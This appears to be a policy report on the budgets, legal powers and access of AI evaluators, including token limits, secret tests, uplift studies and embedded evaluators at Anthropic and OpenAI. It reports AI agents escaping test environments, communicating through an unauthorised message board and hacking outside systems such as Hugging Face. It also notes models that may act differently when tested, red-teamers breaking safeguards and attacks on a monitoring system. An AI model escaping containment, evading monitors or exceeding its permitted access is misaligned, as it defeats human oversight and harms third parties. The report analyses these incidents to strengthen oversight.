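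The choice of set-up can greatly affect a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a test in which a model has to work out how to play unfamiliar games. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one set-up and 98.6% with another that cost a third less.

### How much computing each attempt gets

An evaluator can also spend its computing budget on longer attempts. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with 100 million tokens could run one attempt of that full length or forty attempts of 2.5 million each. All forty short attempts would fail, even if the model could finish the range with more tokens.

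Harder tasks take more tokens. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the most important for judging danger.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports how models performed under different token limits on private cyber tests from AISI and the evaluation company Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved at a limit of 10 million tokens but were solved at 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the model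 would need about 650 million tokens per attempt to reach 50%. A richer tester would therefore see more, but each further gain of the same size would take twice as many additional tokens as the last.

Low token limits can also make AI progress look slower than it is. AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that it can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

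AISI still uses the 2.5 million limit for comparisons over time, although it knows this understates what models can do. Without the limit, the newest models complete nearly every task in the collection, so AISI can't calculate a horizon. In May 2026 the longest task took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. The 14-hour estimate therefore seems to exceed the length of any task AISI had. Harder tasks would have made the estimate more reliable, but extra computing power would not.

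More computing power raises AI models' scores on some tests but makes hardly any difference on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. On 12 problems from the mathematics test FrontierMath, a tenfold increase in tokens raised scores by an average of 12 percentage points. On a set of medical questions, allowing about 600 times the usual number of tokens added only 0.3 points.

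They also found that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview stopped improving at The Last Ones before it reached 100 million tokens, whereas the AI Security Institute had reported in April that the earlier checkpoint was still improving at that limit. No single token budget is large enough for every model, so an evaluator has to check whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out, and report the result.

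### What the tests cost

| Test | Published | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 21,730 attempts by nine models | 2025 | About $40,000 in total, or $1.84 per attempt | Princeton researchers |
| AISI's shorter cyber tasks, up to 50 million tokens | 2026 | $10 per attempt on average, always under $60 | AISI |
| Irregular's cyber tasks, up to 1,000 steps | 2026 | Under $1 to nearly $100 per attempt | AISI |
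| The Last Ones, 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | 2026 | About $85 per attempt | The Decoder |
| The Last Ones, 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 | 2026 | About $46 per attempt | The Decoder |
| The Last Ones, 100 million tokens, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | $1.19 per attempt | The Decoder |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | $17,332 to $49,791 per setting | ARC Prize |

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's cost figures for The Last Ones. At those prices, 200 attempts with Claude Opus would cost $17,000, which even CAISSI could afford. Repeating a test across many models and settings is more expensive. ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra at twelve settings cost about $360,000 in total, or 3.6% of CAISSI's yearly allocation. A body that did this for every new model and every danger would soon run out of money.

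These prices suggest that a public evaluator should compare its computing budget with those of likely attackers, not with the developer's. AISI can easily match a criminal who spends $119 on 100 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but a hostile government could spend millions, and AISI can't be sure what such an attacker would find. Prices also fall, so criminals may be able to afford an attack next year that only a government can afford now. Evaluators therefore need to test with more computing power than ordinary attackers currently use.

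IFP's $84 million budget for a fully equipped CAISSI allocates more to developing tests and standards ($24.6 million) than to monitoring AI and running the tests ($13.7 million), excluding computing. IFP sets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million.

Recent experience suggests that CAISSI's tests would need major updates sooner than IFP assumes. IFP expects the tests to run for many years once built, but Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warns that tests meant to stay hard for years now last only months. No model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026. AISI then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve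 Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run, although the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An evaluator that had moved its engineers to other work after building its tests would have needed them back within the year.

### Developers want the same test writers

Developers need specialists to write tasks for training as well as for testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, software scores the result, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Like a test, a training task consists of a simulated environment, tools and a way of scoring, so someone who can build a realistic corporate network for AISI's tests could build a similar one for a developer to train models in.

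Developers spend heavily on this work. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments within a year, about 40 times what IFP would give CAISSI for developing tests and standards. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade tasks for developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying these professionals more than $1.5 million a day. At that rate, it would pay them about $550 million a year, roughly six times AISI's funding.

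Public evaluators may still be able to hire writers despite this spending. A doctor who writes training questions for a developer can also write test questions for AISI, and an evaluator that needs only a few hundred questions can afford the going rate. But the doctor may use the same ideas for both. The developer's model would then have trained on questions similar to AISI's secret ones, even though nobody leaked any. An evaluator could ask writers what else they have worked on, or pay for exclusive work, which would cost more, especially in fields with only a few dozen experts.

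Developers have also bought companies that make testing tools, or hired their teams:

- In April 2025 OpenAI hired the team behind Context.ai, which made software for evaluating AI models.
- In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data and runs evaluations, and hired its chief executive.
- In August 2025 Anthropic hired the founders and much of the staff of Humanloop, whose software helped businesses test AI products.
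- In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes software for finding security flaws in AI applications.

Most of these companies helped businesses check that their AI products worked, so public evaluators lost little of the expertise they need for testing dangerous abilities. The Scale deal mattered more because the US AI Safety Institute had chosen Scale in February 2025 as the first outside company to evaluate models on its behalf, and four months later a developer owned almost half of it. Google and OpenAI soon cut back their business with Scale, presumably because they did not want a competitor's partner to see their plans. Public evaluators have a similar reason to be careful about which companies they rely on for secret tests.

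Some private testers still have tests that the best models can't finish. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that uses real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown security flaws, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those in the top category. Real software changes constantly, so testers get new targets without having to build a network from scratch. But they have to report any serious flaw a model finds to the software's maker, and the flaw is no longer useful as a test once the maker has fixed it and published the details.

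### FrontierMath and the limits of a secret test

FrontierMath is a mathematics test that an AI developer paid for. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, introduced it in November 2024 as a collection of unpublished problems that would take specialist mathematicians hours or days. At the time, the best models solved less than 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25%.

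Epoch did not at first disclose that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath benchmark, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know. In January 2025 Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a held-out set of 50. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch said that it should have been more open with the contributors.

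The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better set-up in its December test, the two tests used different selections of problems, and the public o3 was not the same model as the one tested in December. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems. But outsiders could not tell how much each of these differences contributed to the gap, and because OpenAI had access to the problems, they had to take its word that it had not trained on them.

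Evaluators can partly check for memorisation by withholding some problems from the developer. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems its developer has seen. If the model has memorised some of the answers, it should do worse on the 50 withheld problems. But with so few withheld problems, a gap of up to about 13 percentage points could easily be chance, so the check would catch extensive memorisation but miss a mild case. A larger withheld set would detect smaller gaps, but it would take more specialists to write, and they are scarce.

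Developers gain from a different kind of leak in safeguard tests. If a developer knew the 200 harmful requests that an evaluator planned to send, it could train its model to refuse those requests and a few variations. The model would pass the test but might still answer the same requests in different words. Keeping the requests private prevents this.

Keeping a test private is difficult if the developer runs the model. To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally sends each question to the developer's computers, where the developer could record it. The evaluator keeps the answers secret, but a developer with good mathematicians or security engineers could work them out. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, though the evaluator may be unable to check whether the developer complies. If anyone can download the model, as with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, the evaluator can run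 the whole test on its own machines.

Two American projects address parts of this problem. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, will grade models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to work with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose software is meant to let evaluators run a test while protecting both the developer's model and the test owner's data. If the software works well enough, a hospital or a weapons laboratory could contribute test questions without handing them over to anyone.

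However, keeping a test secret doesn't stop models from becoming capable enough to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy without a leak. Secrecy also doesn't help if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, or if the questions measure the wrong ability.

### Studies with human participants

Most of these tests measure what a model can do by itself. For biological and chemical weapons, governments also want to know whether a model helps people succeed who otherwise could not. Researchers call this help "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who have a model's help with people who don't. These studies need participants, supervisors and sometimes a laboratory, so extra computing power does little to reduce their cost.

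In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies, and discussed 16 studies with them. Six of the studies were mainly about biology, and seven examined how a model might help someone cause serious harm. The median study had 110 participants, with a range from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000.

A study with 110 people can reliably detect only large effects. Suppose 10% of novices complete a laboratory task without a model. With two equal groups, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the model's help only if it raised the success rate to about 32%. Doubling the number of people who could make a weapon would be serious, but researchers would need about 400 people to have the same chance of detecting an increase from 10% to 20%.

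ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session. At that rate, 400 people working for 40 hours each would cost about $1.2 million, not including a laboratory or supervisors. A single study of one or two models would therefore use about an eighth of CAISSI's yearly allocation. Novices might accept less, but an evaluator would still have to find 400 suitable people who could each spare a week.

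Money doesn't solve some of the other problems the experts described. A developer may update the model or change its safety filters halfway through a study, so that early and late participants use different products. Paskov and colleagues list fixed versions of the model as a remedy, but the developer of a commercial model has to agree to keep the old version running. Fair comparison groups are also getting harder to find, because people now use AI in much of their ordinary work. A study of people who have hardly used a chatbot may also underestimate what a more practised user could do a year later.

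Evaluators also learn less from one another's uplift studies than they could. The experts expected three of the 16 studies to remain unpublished for security or commercial reasons, and published studies often leave out details of their methods. A public evaluator with the right clearances might be able to read the full versions and so avoid repeating expensive mistakes.

CAISSI is now trying to establish common practice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence, announced draft guidance on 24 November, open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Shared methods would let evaluators in different countries combine their results. Four studies with 100 participants each could together detect an effect that none of them would find alone, if they used the same task, model and definition of success.

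### What AISI finds with its present budget

Despite these limits, AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested by May 2026, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The New York Times. Its red team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* says that safeguards are getting harder to break, but that AISI's red team had never failed to break them.

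AISI has also been quick. It published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. The testing probably took longer, because AISI had access before the announcement, but the results came out early enough for security experts to cite them widely. Less than eight months after reporting that a model had finished The Last Ones, AISI had built harder ranges and published results from the hardest.

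This record is strong evidence against the claim that an evaluator with fewer resources must fail. It is weaker evidence that AISI finds everything important, because breaking a safeguard requires only one success. Nobody outside AISI and the developers can count the dangers that AISI missed. A better check would be for AISI and a developer to test the same model separately, record their results before comparing them, and publish the differences. If the developer regularly found dangerous abilities that AISI had missed, the two could investigate whether the cause was too few attempts, too few tokens or a worse set-up.

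AISI also needed developers to give it access to models with their cyber safeguards turned off, which it could not buy elsewhere. It used this access to test the models that solved Zero Energy, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

### Free software and AI testers

Inspect, AISI's free testing software, saves other evaluators a lot of engineering work. If building something similar would take two engineers six months, each evaluator that uses Inspect instead would save $350,000, based on IFP's estimate of $350,000 per employee per year. The ten members of the International Network would together save $3.5 million. They would also save time, which may matter more to a new institute with an unreleased model to test next month.

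Inspect also gives other evaluators some of AISI's skill at elicitation. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attempt can exceed that limit. Inspect can replace the earlier part of the record with a summary that the model writes, so the attempt can continue. McFadyen and colleagues used this standard feature with every model in their main experiment. They also let models submit another answer after a wrong one, which raised scores on all five main benchmarks by 6 to 17 percentage points. Any evaluator with Inspect could do much the same without inventing its own method.

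Inspect does not supply tokens or secret test questions. The evaluations that come with it are public, so developers can train on them. If every institute uses Inspect, a fault in it could affect all their results at once. Members of the Network could reduce that risk by occasionally running an important test with different software.

AI agents can also do some of the testing. In one project, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had several models look for security weaknesses in a computing system. One model combined five steps into an attack that would let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the attack but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The tokens used to find it cost less than £150, and those for the whole project cost less than £1,000, which would pay one of AISI's best-paid specialists for about a day and a half. These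 figures leave out the engineers' time setting up the project and checking the results, which probably cost more than the tokens.

Agents could do similar work throughout an evaluation, such as drafting test tasks, trying different set-ups and reading transcripts. This would help a small evaluator most where it is short of staff. If an agent can try ten set-ups overnight, the evaluator no longer needs an engineer to try them one by one. A person still has to decide whether the agent's tests measure anything useful and whether a reported success is genuine.

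The best agents, however, run on the developers' own models. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, an OpenAI model graded the answers on two of the five main benchmarks, including answers from other OpenAI models. Nothing suggests that it favoured them, but an evaluator that grades with a developer's model should compare its grades with those of people and other companies' models. The developer also sets the model's price, decides when to retire it and chooses which requests it refuses, so an agent that runs on it may refuse to plan the attacks needed to test defences. Developers can also test their products with newer models that they have not released to anyone else.

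A public evaluator could avoid this dependence by running downloadable models on government computers. In a July 2026 comparison, the AI Security Institute found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading commercial models at hacking. An evaluator that used only downloadable models could keep its questions secret and control its own tools, but those tools would be several months behind the newest models it was checking.

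## Legal powers, embedded evaluators and knowledge only governments hold

An evaluator whose own tools are months behind the newest models needs the developer's help to keep up, which it can get by law or by agreement. It may also know things the developer doesn't, because governments hold secret information that companies can't buy.

### What the AI Office can demand

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains the three articles of the EU AI Act that set out the AI Office's powers, which have been in force since 2 August 2026.

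Article 91 lets the office require a developer to hand over its technical documentation, its reports on a model and a summary of the training data. The documentation must cover how the developer trained the model, which British and American evaluators normally don't learn.

Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model when the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or when a panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The office can do the evaluation itself or appoint outside experts. It can demand access through the developer's API, the connection that lets other software send requests to a model, or by other means, including the source code.

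The right to appoint experts could help with the office's hiring problems. A specialist who wouldn't move to Brussels for a one-year contract might accept three months' work on one case. But Christoph warns that very few people are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models, and some of the best will have worked for the company under investigation.

Under Article 93, the office can require a developer to comply with the rules or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

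The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at over €9 billion. The maximum fine therefore keeps pace with a developer's revenue, while public salaries fall further behind industry pay.

A fine still deters only if the developer expects the office to find out. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €30 billion would gain €200 million by hiding a worrying test result. The maximum fine is €900 million, so even if the developer expects to be fined the full amount when caught, hiding the result is profitable if the chance of detection is below 22%. The office therefore needs people who can tell from a set of documents that something is missing. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models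 by 2030. The office's two most relevant units have 71 people, and it plans to add about 40 in 2027, for a total of about 110.

Unlike the FDA, the office does not approve products before they go on sale. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

### The first four months of enforcement

According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it asks a developer about possible problems, and to use its formal powers only if the answers don't satisfy it. It also held such talks before August, when it could not compel developers to reply. Developers now have more reason to answer fully, because the office can follow a vague answer with a formal demand.

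The office's first big test involves OpenAI and Anthropic, which both disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Euronews reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month.

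The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents. If the lawyers are right, the strongest of the three evaluators has no authority over a model during the months when it may be most dangerous.

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, suggests how long such cases take. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of the rules taking effect, but fined nobody in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. In that time, an AI developer would probably replace the model under investigation several times. But the Commission could demand documents throughout the case, and Christoph thinks opening cases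 early made other platforms take the rules more seriously.

### Voluntary access in Britain and America

In Britain and the United States, evaluators have to ask developers for access to unreleased models. This has worked well for some purposes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, the flaws let an outsider take control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

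OpenAI had good reason to welcome this help, since it got expert testing of a product it wanted to sell. A developer gains much less by revealing how it trains its models or what it uses them for internally. Voluntary access therefore tends to work best for finding faults that the developer also wants to fix. Anthropic faced no penalty when it kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but a developer that refused to give the AI Office access under Article 92 could be fined.

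In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This prompted Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, to write to Britain's AI minister in September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting rules apply to such incidents and whether the government still considers voluntary commitments sufficient.

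The American government has asked developers to do more of the checking themselves. In September President Trump called for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. But ABC News reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies. Developers promised in the accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and some are now letting those evaluators into their offices.

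### The case for working inside the developer

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with nearly the same access as its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers usually arrive too late. They get the final version of a model shortly before release, but the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. A developer may also use a model internally long before releasing it. The danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every use of the model, which nobody can learn by questioning the model.

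Embedded evaluators also save a lot of money because they can use the developer's computers, test results and monitoring records instead of paying for their own. METR once had one employee spend three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, a test that an outsider could not have run even with a far larger budget. The employee found several new weaknesses.

METR's largest published project at Anthropic was also cheap. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. That is about half a year's work for one person, which would cost a public evaluator about $185,000 at IFP's estimate of $350,000 per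 employee a year, or less than 2% of CAISSI's yearly allocation.

To estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR needed records that the company doesn't publish. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

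### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers announced arrangements to embed evaluators in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic said on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic supplied them with equipment and workspace. A Japanese-language news report by Akinai (2026) adds that they can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

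A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). Each has a narrower task. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can choose its own priorities within that run, but the first phase doesn't cover other runs.

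The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed published terms. The Apollo entries draw on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and on statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The Transluce entries draw on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | What the developer can keep out of the report |
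|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Some sensitive information, though Anthropic can't veto the report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
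| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and some safety documents | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and it decides whether to grant any further access the team requests. Transluce can publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers, so readers can see what it was unable to examine. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but considers them a retreat, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September.

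The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because access to those models is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full report, but it could not tell the public or a government.

Under a different restriction, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumors from reaching readers, but it also shields OpenAI when an employee describes a problem that left no written record. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

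OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. A short delay makes sense if a report describes a security flaw that the company hasn't fixed, but a long one could make the report useless because developers replace their models so quickly.

Neither METR nor Transluce takes payment for this work. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, and OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing and equipment. Goodfire is harder to classify as independent because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The Information has reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If an evaluator's owners want to sell, a developer with enough money can buy it and end its independence without breaking any agreement.

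### More access and more to redact

METR has already had both kinds of agreement with Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but the reviewers had seen only that report, so they had few secrets to reveal.

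METR was able to see much more in the project on research speed. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and list the important kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. The project began two months before Anthropic announced the October terms, so later reports may contain more.

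Readers of that report have to trust METR's judgement, and the evidence they can see leaves room for disagreement. One of METR's measures is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. For Anthropic's models, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less well adapted to such tests than other companies' models. Someone who could see the redacted evidence might be able to choose between these explanations.

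Embedding evaluators narrows the gap between what they know and what the developer knows, but leaves much of the gap between the developer and everyone else. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers this a serious problem currently because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might escape human control. An accountant can verify a company's profits in private because accountants agree on how to calculate profit. When experts disagree about how to measure something, they need to see the evidence to improve their methods.

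A public evaluator could do more than METR with evidence that it can't publish. Officials with the right clearance could read the full report and act on it, such as by demanding changes under Article 93, whereas METR can't order Anthropic to change anything. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also points to social ties that METR itself disclosed. Some of its staff are close to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

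### What happened to examiners inside banks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended embedding evaluators by comparing it to banking, where examiners from the Federal Reserve and other agencies have desks inside large banks, attend internal meetings and can read almost any record. The law entitles them to this access, so a bank cannot remove an examiner who finds something embarrassing. If embedding works, examiners with this much access and protection should have supervised banks well.

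In 2009 the president of the New York Fed, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had failed to prevent the financial crisis. Beim interviewed about two dozen people there and found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. They often found problems, but their findings had to pass through so many layers of approval that little was left by the end. One employee told Beim of seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

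Beim advised the New York Fed to hire experts who would speak up and to encourage them to do so. It hired many specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at the investment bank Goldman Sachs in late 2011. The New York Fed fired her seven months later. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published some of the recordings.

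In one recording, the head of the team calls a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". Goldman was to hold some of Santander's shares for a while, which would make Santander's finances look stronger to European regulators. The contract seemed to require Goldman to notify the New York Fed and wait for its approval, and the examiners planned to ask why Goldman hadn't. When they met Goldman's executives, the head of the team raised the question so mildly that it had little effect. Afterwards, his colleagues discussed whether they had been too hard on Goldman.

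Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her bosses pressed her to change that view. The New York Fed said it had fired her for poor performance and that her account was wrong. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014, ruling that the whistleblower protection law didn't cover her complaint, so the court never decided who was right about Goldman. The recordings cover one team at one bank, and the journalists chose which of the 46 hours to broadcast. But the recordings are consistent with what Beim had heard from other staff two years before Segarra arrived.

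The New York Fed's examiners had wide access, legal backing and, after 2009, more expertise. A bigger budget would not have made the head of the team ask a blunter question. The failure was closer to capture than to a lack of capacity, although nobody has shown that anyone at the New York Fed hoped for a job or any other reward. People who see the same executives every week may find it unpleasant to accuse them.

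The Federal Reserve responded by taking some power away from the people on site. A committee run from Washington now oversees the supervision of the largest banks, so an examiner's local boss no longer makes the final decision. In 2014 the Federal Reserve began a review of whether senior officials heard about disagreements within examination teams. In 2017 it required more of its senior examiners to wait a year before joining a bank they had supervised.

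Even after these reforms, supervisors have not always followed up on the problems they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough. These supervisors worked in a different regional office from Segarra's, so the problem was not confined to New York.

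An AI evaluator could adopt some of the reforms from the start. Its staff inside a developer could send their findings to colleagues outside who have no contact with the developer's staff and who would decide how serious the findings are. The evaluator could also move people between developers every year or so, and record any disagreement instead of insisting on a single view. Newcomers would need time to learn a company's systems, but in a team of six, replacing two people every four months would give everyone a year on site and always leave four who already knew the systems.

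METR has an advantage over bank examiners because it publishes its reports and can say when Anthropic has removed something. Examiners must keep nearly everything they find secret, so the public learned how the New York Fed handled the Santander deal only through hidden recordings. But METR also has more reason to be deferential than any examiner at Goldman did, because it has no legal right to be inside the company it evaluates.

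### Secrets that help an evaluator

Governments know things about weapons and foreign attackers that developers are not allowed to know. Since 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. The agency gave the company a list of warning signs without revealing the secrets behind them. The two then built a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the filter was right 96% of the time in early tests. Anthropic could not have obtained the list by hiring experts, because disclosing the underlying information to an uncleared company is a crime.

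Intelligence about attackers can also help an evaluator decide what to test. Suppose making a weapon takes ten steps, and intelligence agencies know that most groups that have tried got stuck at the seventh. A developer without this knowledge might test all ten equally and report that its model helps with only one. If that one is the seventh, the model is much more dangerous than the result makes it look. A small, well-informed test of the seventh step would be more useful than an expensive test of all ten.

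According to NIST, the American evaluator's remit includes working with the intelligence agencies and the departments of defence, energy and homeland security. But it leads only unclassified evaluations. An executive order of June 2026 assigned the classified cyber tests to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. According to Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the head of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The people who work with developers every day are therefore in different organisations from those with the secrets, and can make little use of that knowledge unless it is shared with them.

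### Comparing rivals and testing without consent

A public evaluator that tests several developers' models can see which company is falling behind. If AISI needs six hours to break one model's safeguards and six weeks to break another's, it can ask the first company why it hasn't adopted better protection. Neither company could make that comparison before release, because rivals don't show each other unfinished models.

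Private evaluators can do this too. In February and March 2026 METR assessed the risks from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. A private evaluator that all the leading developers trust can therefore get better access than a government they don't trust. But it needs each company's consent for every new assessment, which the companies can use to bargain for gentler treatment.

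Two governments can also pool their resources. The British and American institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before their release, and the 2026 test of Kimi K3 was also a joint project. If one institute has a good cyber range and the other a good set of biology questions, neither has to build both for a joint test. Working together also gives both some protection if a developer deals with only one of them, as long as the terms of access let that institute share its results.

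The institutes could test Kimi K3 without permission because it is downloadable, and CAISI has tested other Chinese models the same way. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. A rich developer has no advantage in such tests because it can't refuse access or redact the report.

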